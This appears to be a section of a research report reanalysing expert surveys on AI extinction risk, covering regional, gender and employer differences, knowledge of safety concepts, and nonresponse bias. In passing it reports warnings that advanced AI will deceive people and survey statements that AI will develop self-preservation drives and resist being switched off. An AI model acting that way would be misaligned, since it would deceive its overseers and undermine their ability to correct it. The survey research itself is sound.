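Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than other researchers, and their median answer to the extinction question is twice as high. They also assign a higher probability to very good outcomes. The timelines explanation predicted some of this pattern, but the size of the differences is uncertain from the figures Grace and colleagues published.

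### The 2023 answers by region of first degree

Grace and colleagues report median answers to both ESPAI risk questions by region of undergraduate study. They group Europe with the rest of the world outside Asia and North America for the long-run impact question, but report it separately for the extinction question.

| Median answer | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI "extremely good" | 15% | 10% | 10% |
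| HLMI "on balance good" | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| HLMI neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HLMI "on balance bad" | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| HLMI "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction question | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Respondents educated in Asia look more optimistic on the long-run impact question, where they put more weight on both kinds of good outcome and less on moderately bad ones. But they look more pessimistic on the extinction question.

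Grace and colleagues give regional group sizes only for the HLMI forecasts, which came from 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. They do not say whether the regional extinction medians come from one version of the question or from all three. If the medians come from the general version, and its respondents had the same regional mix as the HLMI forecasters, about 480 of those respondents had studied in Asia, 385 in Europe and 320 in North America.

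The regional difference behind the extinction medians could be small, because respondents tend to give round numbers and a few changed answers can double a median. Among everyone who answered the general version, 47% gave at least 10%. Asia's median of 10% means that about half or more of the Asian group did so. If exactly half did, the share elsewhere was about 45% (0.39 × 50 + 0.61 × 45 ≈ 47), a gap of 5 points with a margin of error of about 6. If 60% did, the share elsewhere was about 39%, a gap of 21 points, which is well outside that margin. The published medians fit both cases. Counting the answers of 10% or more in each region would show which is closer, if the released data include region.

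### The gap in expected HLMI dates

The evidence for a regional difference is much stronger for timing. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents educated in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those educated in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Europeans were in between, and in the team's regression they expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as respondents educated in Asia.

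The team also asked about the automation of particular jobs, and the gap varied widely from job to job. The table gives the median number of years from 2016.

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America | Asia as a share of North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 | 96% |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 | 88% |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 | 77% |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 | 62% |
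| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 | 50% |

Respondents educated in Asia and North America nearly agreed about when machines would replace truck drivers, but the Asian group expected shop staff to be replaced in half the time the North American group did. Respondents educated in Europe gave the earliest forecast for the replacement of AI researchers. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations that year, and perhaps 30 of them had studied in Asia, so chance could explain much of the variation between jobs. Still, the Asian forecast is earlier than the North American one in every row.

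The gap was still significant in 2022, but Grace and colleagues do not give its size in years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the original write-up of that round, gives only overall figures.

The 2023 difference of 11 years is not directly comparable with the 2016 difference of 44. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, whose respondents gave the latest dates, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined. Forecasts had also become shorter overall. The two rounds can be roughly compared by treating each combined forecast as a weighted average of the regional ones. In 2016 the overall wait was 45 years and about a third of respondents with a known region had studied in Asia, so the wait among everyone else was about 52 years. In 2023 the overall wait was 24 years, which implies about 17 years for Asia and 28 for everyone else. Respondents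 educated in Asia therefore expected to wait 57% as long as the others in 2016 and 61% as long in 2023. Combined forecasts are not exact weighted averages, but the gap may hardly have changed in proportional terms.

The share of respondents educated in Asia rose from about 33% to 39% between 2016 and 2023, but this explains little of the general move towards earlier dates. Even with a 22-year gap between their forecasts and everyone else's, the rise would make the overall forecast only a little more than a year earlier.

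### Education, residence and nationality

Suppose a researcher grew up in China, took a first degree in Beijing, earned a doctorate in California and now works for a company in Seattle. The ESPAI would classify this person under Asia. The NLP Metasurvey and the London survey, which record where people live or work, would classify the same person under the United States. The researcher's nationality might be Chinese or, after naturalisation, American. A colleague born in Seattle to Chinese parents would count as North American on all three measures.

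Many AI researchers work outside the region they come from. Grace and colleagues used undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin in 2016, and noted that many of their Asian respondents had since left Asia to study or work. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed more than 300 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Most respondents worked in north-western Europe or North America, and more respondents came from other parts of the world than worked in them.

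Region of first degree is the better measure if people form their expectations of technology while growing up, and residence is better if they absorb the opinions of the colleagues and newspapers around them. An ESPAI result for "Asia" combines people who stayed there after their first degree with people who left, so it does not describe opinion in Asian laboratories. Those who left may have differed from the start. The result also combines researchers from China, India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries, who may not agree with one another.

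A survey that recorded both where researchers were educated and where they live now could separate the influence of each. Current surroundings would seem to matter little if researchers educated in Asia who now work in the United States gave the same answers as those who stayed in Asia, and to matter more if they answered like their American-educated colleagues. The second result might also occur because people who already shared American views were more likely to emigrate. The comparison would need a large sample, since splitting 480 respondents educated in Asia into two equal groups would leave a margin of error of 9 points on the difference between them.

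### Regional evidence from other surveys

The London survey covered 92 countries but had few respondents in most of them. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 714 respondents worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries, and that 60% of these respondents were in China or India. Based on the percentages, about 300 were in China and 130 in India, which leaves an average of six in each of the other 45 countries.

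The team tested whether people's greatest worries varied with gender, sector, optimism, opinions about the public's understanding, and whether they thought human-level AI was inevitable, but did not test region. Because they were comparing researchers around the world with the British public, they checked whether researchers based in the United Kingdom differed from the rest on any major issue, and found no substantial differences. Roughly 400 of the researchers were based in the UK, so the check would probably have detected a large difference on a question that everyone answered.

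A comparison of China and the United States on existential risk would be much less informative. If 3.4% of respondents in each country named it as their greatest worry, that would be only about nine people in China. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, which is large relative to 3.4%. Even if researchers in China named existential risk half as often as those in the United States, the survey would probably not detect the difference.

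Correlations between traits and answers in the NLP Metasurvey were at most 0.25, but that limit still allows large differences between a small region and everyone else. If a tenth of respondents lived in one region, their rate of agreement with the statement about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war could differ from everyone else's by about 40 percentage points. The survey also reached too few people in Asia for a precise comparison.

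Specialists in AI risk are even more concentrated in the West. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 211 participants whose region was known (out of 272), 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia and 2 in Africa. A comparison of Asia with North America would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, and two participants are too few to represent Africa.

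In some surveys, the groups being compared also differ by region. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 authors from leading AI conferences and 825 adults in the United States in May 2024. Among the researchers, 46% agreed that AI systems able to feel and perceive would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without that ability, compared with 59% of the American public. The gap may come from expertise, but part of it could come from region, because the public sample was from one country and AI conferences draw authors from many.

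*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports a survey of opinion in China. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners collected 1,032 questionnaires between May and July 2021. Most came from young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI, and others from people in different fields. The central questions were whether people can build AI with general, human-like abilities and whether they should. The answers would not convert into ESPAI probabilities, because someone can think such AI should not exist without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

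According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction in a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. This is compatible with the ESPAI, in which researchers educated in Asia gave the highest median, because a person who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction will still rank it last if they give every other threat a higher figure. The ESPAI also sampled a different population, researchers who publish at international conferences, and many of those from China have left the country.

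### Timelines, optimism and pessimism

General optimism about AI would explain why respondents educated in Asia give more weight to very good outcomes, but it should also lower their extinction estimates. General pessimism would explain their higher extinction median but not their long-run answers. The timelines explanation fits the results better than either, because it predicted more concern among respondents educated in Asia but little or no gap on the long-run impact question, where the median for "extremely bad" is the same in every region.

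The explanation has trouble with the size of the extinction gap. For a catastrophe that only HLMI could cause, the relationship is:

P(catastrophe by a deadline) = P(HLMI by the deadline) × P(catastrophe by the deadline, given HLMI by then)

If two researchers both see an 8% chance of catastrophe within the century given that HLMI arrives by then, but one gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving in that time and the other gives it 80%, their overall estimates of catastrophe within the century are 7.2% and 6.4%. For timing alone to produce estimates of 10% and 5%, the first researcher would have to consider HLMI twice as likely to arrive before the deadline. An 11-year gap between forecasts cannot produce that difference over a century when the combined forecast already reaches 50% after 24 years. Without a deadline, timing should matter even less, because the two researchers would differ only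 in the chance they give to HLMI never arriving.

Expecting HLMI sooner could therefore produce a small real difference that rounding turns into medians of 5% and 10%, but it could not plausibly double most people's estimates. Fear that too little time is left to make HLMI safe could add to the effect, but that fear should also raise the answers for "extremely bad" on the long-run impact question, and the medians do not show such an increase.

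Expecting HLMI early does not explain the extra weight on very good outcomes either, because that question also has respondents assume that HLMI exists. A broader belief that AI will be extremely powerful would explain more of the pattern, since someone who holds it might expect HLMI soon, expect great benefits from it and give extinction a higher probability. But this belief should also make "extremely bad" outcomes seem more likely, so it does not explain the equal medians on that question.

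Comparing researchers from different regions who expect HLMI at about the same date would test the timelines explanation more directly. If timing causes the gap in extinction estimates, the gap should mostly vanish in this comparison. About 62% of respondents forecast HLMI. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, about 300 people educated in Asia and 200 educated in North America answered both the HLMI question and the general extinction question. The margin of error would be about 9 points before dividing respondents by expected date. Pooling the three versions of the extinction question would reduce it to about 6 points, so the test would work only if the original gap were fairly large.

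The other explanations fit the data less well or make no prediction. The exposure explanation predicted higher estimates from researchers educated in North America, although many of those educated in Asia may have encountered the arguments after moving to North America. The technical-knowledge explanation predicted no regional gap, and the data are too imprecise to reject it.

### National debate

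Researchers may also take their views from the public debate around them, but this would not by itself explain why respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner in every ESPAI round with published results. If public debate shaped forecasts, the earliest should come from the United States rather than China. *What is AGI*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article that draws on meetings between Chinese, American and European experts, describes intense, almost daily discussion in the United States of when human-level AI will arrive. Official statements in China are more cautious.

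The timing also makes a Chinese debate about human-level AI an unlikely cause of the gap in HLMI forecasts. The gap already existed in 2016, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance notes that people in China were less familiar with ideas such as artificial general intelligence in mid-2021 than in 2023, when its report came out.

More recently, prominent Chinese scientists have warned of extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites two. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has called for attention to existential risks and warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, has an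 interest in showing that China would cooperate, but the warnings have also appeared in China's official press. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview, Zeng explains why safety should come before speed. Researchers in China can evidently encounter the argument without American sources.

The wider public seems much more hopeful. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, many Chinese scholars, investors and entrepreneurs attribute this optimism to the speed of China's modernisation, which has made people used to radical change and led them to associate technology with progress. Some parents also trust the government to keep harmful products off the market. The students in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* were less inclined to support a pause in AI development than American adults, whose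 support ranged from 51% to 61% across two polls. Still, 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI.

Experience of rapid modernisation could explain two of the regional differences. People who have watched their country transform within a generation may find it easier to believe that machines will soon surpass people and that the result will be good. This is compatible with the timelines explanation, since it would give a reason for the early HLMI dates. It explains the extinction median less well, and it fits China better than Japan, which modernised much earlier. Separate forecasts for Chinese and Japanese researchers would therefore be a useful test.

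### Language and the use of scales

The regional differences could come partly from how respondents understood the questions. AI Impacts' published questions are in English, and O’Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English. Everyone they contacted had published in English, but someone who can write a technical paper in English might still misread a phrase like "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who took "disempowerment" to mean that people would lose influence over some decisions would give it a higher probability than someone who imagined humanity permanently losing control of its future. The long-run impact question does not contain the word, so a misunderstanding could raise extinction estimates without changing the answers for "extremely bad", which is the pattern in the medians for Asia.

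The European results count against a simple version of this account. Most people who took a first degree in continental Europe also learned English as a second language, yet the European median was 5%, the same as the North American one. The comparison is not decisive, because some European languages share more vocabulary with English than Chinese or Korean does. Translating the extinction question and randomly assigning bilingual researchers to answer the original or the translation would test the account directly.

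People also differ in how they use scales. Some favour the middle whatever the question, while others readily choose the ends. Survey researchers call a stable habit of this kind a response style. If response styles vary by region, two groups with the same beliefs will give different answers. In 2022, AI Impacts found that 25% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of exactly 0%. Some may have considered it impossible, and others may have written zero for anything very unlikely. If rounding down to zero were more common in one region, respondents there would appear less concerned than others with the same beliefs.

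A preference for middling answers would push a low probability upwards, towards 50%, and so could raise the extinction median in Asia. On the long-run impact question, it would pull the five answers towards an even split of 20% each. Compared with North Americans, respondents educated in Asia should then have given "extremely good" and "extremely bad" more, and "on balance good" and "on balance bad" less uneven amounts. The medians do not follow this pattern:

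| Outcome | North America | Asia | Direction relative to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good" | 10% | 15% | Closer |
| "On balance good" | 25% | 30% | Further away |
| "On balance bad" | 15% | 10% | Further away |
| "Extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | No change |

Only one of the four answers moved as this response style predicts. The remaining pattern looks more like a real shift in favour of good outcomes. More complicated response habits could still affect the extinction question, which doesn't require respondents to weigh their estimate against other outcomes.

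The HLMI forecasts offer another way to test whether the regional gap comes from a habit of giving high or low probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of respondents to give the number of years until HLMI would reach a fixed probability, and half to give its probability by fixed dates. In 2023, the forecast wait for a 50% chance was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed dates, a difference larger than the 11-year gap between regions. Because assignment was random, the format could not create a regional gap by itself, but regions might respond differently to it. Such a habit would affect only the respondents who had to supply probabilities, so if Asian forecasts are also earlier among those who supplied years, it cannot be the whole explanation.

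Some respondents might instead habitually name short periods. This habit should shorten all their forecasts by roughly the same proportion, but the 2016 answers about jobs do not fit that pattern well. Respondents educated in Asia expected about the same wait as North Americans for automated truck driving but half the wait for automated retail. The groups were small, so the individual ratios are unreliable, but the near agreement on truck driving suggests that people were judging the tasks. AI Impacts could measure this habit directly in a future survey by asking every respondent to estimate something with a known answer, such as the chance of a major earthquake in a given city within a century, and comparing the errors by region.

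## Prior thought, safety knowledge, employer and gender as rival predictors

Research area, seniority and region are indirect measures. Where people studied, for example, can affect their views on AI risk only through something else, such as the arguments they have met or their colleagues. A few surveys have asked about some of these more direct influences. Knowing the arguments should predict concern better than region does if the exposure explanation is right, and working for a company should also predict it better than region does if the interest explanation is right.

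### Field's survey of safety knowledge

Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and participants in the ERA:AI fellowship. The paper reports a sample of 111, but its occupation percentages fit 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, a total of 86. About 25 respondents therefore seem not to have stated their job, probably because they stopped early. Only 87 reached the last third of the survey.

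Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts included scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should do what people would collectively want if they were wiser and better informed).

| Safety concept | Had never heard of it or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
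|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

The familiarity questions also measure exposure to the safety literature better than exposure to its arguments, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains a neural network does roughly this. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental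 convergence predicts, so at least 14% of respondents accepted something like the idea though they barely knew the term.

### Two clusters of opinion

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI risk. To write them, Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of the Gates interviews, then reworded the most common ones.

Answers to five of the statements were correlated. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who wanted human-level AI soon leaned towards the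 first view, and those who never wanted it built towards the second.

These clusters of beliefs do not show that researchers fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. Many respondents were somewhere in between. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone may think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

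Some respondents gave opposite answers to an open question on the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that a catastrophe is impossible. A third thought the mistake was to focus on rogue AI when the danger lies in slow harm to society, such as growing inequality.

### How closely knowledge and concern are linked

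Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts was "strongly correlated" with lower concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.40 and −0.05.

The safety researchers could account for much of even this weak correlation. Seven of them seem to have rated the statements, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher than the others on familiarity with instrumental convergence (rated from 0 to 4, with answers typically varying by 1.3 points), those seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

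The same problem affects Field's most striking comparison. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the concept that well. The seven safety researchers' average on this statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among those 25, about 21% of the other 18 or so agreed. The remaining gap of 20 points is about as large as the margin of error.

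In this survey, being a safety researcher predicts concern better than knowing the vocabulary does. The correlation between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks are overstated works out at about −0.4. To support the exposure explanation, Field would have to show that academics who know the concepts are more concerned than those who do not. The paper does not report that comparison, and a sample of 57 academics could reveal only a large difference.

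Field's survey also included an experiment that tested exposure more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy on several technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and responses were similar across the passages.

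Because readers were assigned to passages at random, their existing worries cannot explain any difference between the groups. Only about 22 people read each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could therefore have detected a large change in views, but not a modest one or one that develops over months.

### Prior thought in the 2023 ESPAI

The 2023 ESPAI has a much larger sample but a cruder measure of exposure. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and gave an example for each answer. "Very little" meant that they didn't remember having thought about it, "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, "a moderate amount" that they read something about it now and again, "a lot" that they had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" that it had been a particular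 interest.

On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% for those who had thought little or very little about it. The exposure explanation predicts a difference in this direction, though worry may also lead people to think about the subject more.

The difference is probably smaller than it looks. Few people answer exactly 9%, so a median of 9% means that about half of those who had thought "a lot" gave at least 10%. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% of all respondents did so. The share among everyone who had thought less than "a lot" must therefore have been about 45%, roughly 5 percentage points lower. The share could be lower still among people who had thought very little, but only if it was above 45% among those who had thought a moderate amount.

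Answers to the long-run impact question give the exposure explanation less support. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both groups. Among people who had thought more about the subject, the median was higher for "extremely good" outcomes (15% compared with 10%) and lower for "on balance good" ones (25% compared with 30%). Thinking more about the subject seems to be associated with expecting a bigger impact from HLMI at least as much as with expecting a worse one.

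### Two tables that cannot both be right

Another of the paper's tables on prior thought shows a far larger difference. It gives the share of each group who assigned more than 10% probability to the best and worst outcomes of HLMI, and its figures conflict with the medians.

| | Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" | Thought "a little" or "very little" |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good", share giving more than 10% | 41% | 68% |
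| "Extremely good", median | 15% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad", share giving more than 10% | 71% | 34% |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group answers more than 10%, its median must be above 10%, so it cannot be 5%. The figures for "extremely good" also conflict. If the median is 15%, at least half the group must have answered more than 10%, but the table of shares shows only 41% doing so.

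The results for the whole sample show that the table of shares is wrong. According to that table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot and 34% of the 621 who had thought little assigned "extremely bad" a probability of more than 10%, which is about 1,001 people. Among all 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or about 1,027, gave it at least 10%. That leaves only 26 of the other 970 or so, fewer than 3%, although most of them had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount and should fall between the other two groups. The discrepancy is even larger than this, because the 1,027 includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular answer that the table of shares leaves out.

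Swapping the two columns would fix the figures for "extremely good". Of the people who had thought more, 68% would then be above 10%, which fits their median of 15%, and 41% of the others would be, which fits their median of 10%. But the swap would not fix the figures for "extremely bad", because neither group can have 71% above 10% and a median of 5%, so there must be at least one other error. If the columns are reversed, the group sizes may be too, in which case only 621 people had thought a lot about the subject.

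Both tables are in the October 2025 journal version. AI Impacts does not mention a correction on its results page for the survey or in the discussion of prior thought in its FAQ of 31 October 2025.

The medians are reliable figures, unlike the 71% and 34%, because they fit the whole sample's median of 5%, and the FAQ repeats the extinction median of 5% for people who had thought little. Grace and colleagues cite the greater concern of people who had thought more as evidence against the idea that inexperience with small probabilities inflates the answers. The extinction medians still support that argument, but much more weakly than the table of shares does. Counting the answers in the public data, perhaps with the code that accompanies *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, would settle the matter.

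### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Surveys taken at one time cannot show whether learning the arguments changes people's minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the same people's views before and after an evening event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

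About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after the event. The main question was the general version of the ESPAI's extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
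|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers' views changed the most, while people who already knew the arguments mostly kept their views. The exposure explanation predicts this pattern if the first encounter with the arguments matters most. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people.

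However, the study had no comparison group. Some people might have changed their answers after any hour spent thinking about AI, or because a speaker had just told them what to conclude. Forty people filled in only the first questionnaire, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the matched sample exaggerates the effect. The second questionnaire came straight after the event, so it could not show whether the change lasted. Soares also had a stake in the result, as both the speaker and a co-author of the paper.

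The audience was very different from the researchers in the ESPAI. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, the average estimate was about three times the ESPAI's mean of 16.2% for the general version of the question. The event promoted the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who consider the title's claim absurd probably did not attend.

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave no higher estimates than people who knew little about them. This seems to count against the exposure explanation, but this selection might have hidden a link that exists among the general public. People who know little about AI risk and are not worried about it have no reason to attend such an event, so the newcomers in the room were probably more worried than other people who know as little.

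Field's experiment assigned the passages at random but gave people only a few minutes of reading, while Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey studied an hour of argument without a control group. A better test would randomly assign machine learning researchers to an hour on AI risk or an hour on another subject, then ask both groups for their estimates again some months later.

### Academia and industry

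If self-interest shapes views of AI risk, people whose employers profit from AI should be less concerned. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers in academia and industry had the same median, 5%, on both the extinction question and the "extremely bad" outcome in the long-run impact question. Those in industry were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, with medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% in academia.

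The equal medians count against a strong effect of employment on fear of catastrophe, although they can hide a moderate gap. The comparison is also crude, because "industry" covers both an engineer with shares in a leading AI company and a data scientist at a hospital, and a professor may have consulting income or doctoral students who want jobs at the same companies. Bengio's argument about self-image applies equally to both groups.

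Field's results are too imprecise to show whether people in industry and academics hold different views. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 compared with 3.27), but less that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 compared with 2.29). With 14 people from industry, both differences are well within the margin of error of about 0.7 points.

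### Gender and minority status

In the NLP Metasurvey, 36% of all respondents agreed with the statement about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, compared with 46% of women and 53% of people who identified as members of an underrepresented minority.

Michael and colleagues report that about a quarter of the 327 respondents were women and about 26% identified as minorities, so each group had roughly 80 people, with possible overlap. Since 36% of all respondents agreed, about 33% of those other than women must have agreed, which is 13 points lower than among women, with a margin of error of about 12 points. About 30% of respondents outside the minority group must have agreed, which is 23 points lower than among minority respondents, with about the same margin.

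The survey had 32 statements, so comparing answers by gender and by minority status allows 64 tests, and about three would give false positives. The gender gap could easily be one of them. The minority gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it would probably remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

Psychologists have found similar differences in how the American public sees other hazards. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994 that white men rated environmental health risks lower than white women and both men and women of other races did. Much of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings and tended to trust institutions and authorities more. Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found in 1997 that women who worked as scientists also rated the risks of nuclear technology higher than their male colleagues did,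 so ignorance of the science is not a good explanation of the gender difference.

Trust could also affect responses to the NLP statement. The statement covers catastrophes caused by people giving AI systems decisions the systems should not make, so respondents who trust governments and companies less have more reason to agree. None of the five explanations of the disagreement includes this kind of trust. The gap might also reflect region, since whether someone belongs to an underrepresented minority depends partly on the country, and 58% of respondents lived in the United States.

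Grace and colleagues found a different gender gap in the ESPAI, where women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI than men did, both good and bad. This result rests on fewer than 40 women among the 369 respondents whose details the team looked up. The two surveys' findings are compatible if women are more willing to call a small risk plausible. For example, a woman who gives catastrophe a 3% chance may agree with the NLP statement, while a man who gives it 8% may not.

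### Sizes on a common scale

Converting each gap to a correlation allows a rough comparison with region and seniority. The correlations below are given as absolute values and, except for familiarity, are estimates from published percentages and averages.

| Trait | Survey | Answer predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety | Field | Catastrophic risks are overstated | 0.4 |
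| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Field | Catastrophic risks are overstated | 0.23 |
| Minority status | NLP Metasurvey | Catastrophe is plausible | 0.2 |
| Gender | NLP Metasurvey | Catastrophe is plausible | 0.1 |
| First degree in Asia | 2023 ESPAI | Extinction at least 10% likely | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Years in the field | 2023 ESPAI | "Extremely bad" at least 5% likely | Under 0.1 |
| Thinking "a lot" or more about the subject | 2023 ESPAI | Extinction at least 10% likely | 0.05 |

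Prior thought predicts answers to the same ESPAI question no better than region does, and possibly worse. Minority status is a stronger predictor than any known from the ESPAI, but it predicts agreement with a vaguer statement in a different field. Its correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variation, so it leaves nearly all of the disagreement unexplained. The two higher figures, 0.4 and 0.23, both come from Field's survey, where the answers of seven safety researchers produce the first and could account for much of the second.

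## Nonresponse and what it could hide

All these patterns come from people who chose to answer. They made up 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023, and about 5% of the authors the NLP Metasurvey set out to cover. If those who did not respond hold different views, the published figures are wrong for the field as a whole, and a larger sample would reduce sampling error but not this bias. Self-selection can be very strong, as it was in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares questioned. The audience's median estimate was in the 40–60% range, while the median ESPAI respondent answered the same question with 5%.

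### The formula and the bounds it gives

Nonresponse bias is the difference between the respondents' average and the average of everyone the survey was meant to describe:

bias = (share who did not respond) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, but 85% of those surveyed did not respond. If none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, the true share is 0.15 × 58%, or about 9%. If all of them would have, it is about 94%. Narrowing this range requires some assumption about the nonrespondents.

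Suppose that 40% of nonrespondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents. Because nonrespondents make up 85% of the sample, the survey would overstate the true share by 0.85 × 18, or about 15 points. The true share would be about 43%, a minority of the field.

The range is even wider for the NLP Metasurvey, where 36% of respondents agreed with the statement about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The true share could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. If 25% of nonrespondents would agree, the bias is 0.95 × (36 − 25), or about 10 points, and the true share is 26%.

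In both surveys, the size of the bias depends much more on the gap in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents than on the response rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% reduces the multiplier on that gap only from 0.95 to 0.85. An 18-point gap would produce a bias of about 7 points even at a 60% response rate, while a 5-point gap would produce a bias of about 4 points at a 15% response rate.

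### How strongly opinion would have to affect response

The same problem can be expressed in terms of how much more often concerned people respond. The odds of a view are the share who hold it divided by the share who do not, and they follow an exact rule:

odds among respondents = odds in the population × (response rate of people with the view ÷ response rate of everyone else)

The table uses this rule to work back from the published figures to the true shares.

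| Response rate of people with the view, relative to others | "Extremely bad" at least 5% likely (2023 ESPAI) | "Extremely bad" at least 10% likely (2023 ESPAI) | Catastrophe plausible (NLP Metasurvey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 67% | 48% | 46% |
| Equal (published figure) | 58% | 38% | 36% |
| 1.5 times as high | 48% | 29% | 27% |
| Twice as high | 41% | 23% | 22% |
| Three times as high | 32% | 17% | 16% |

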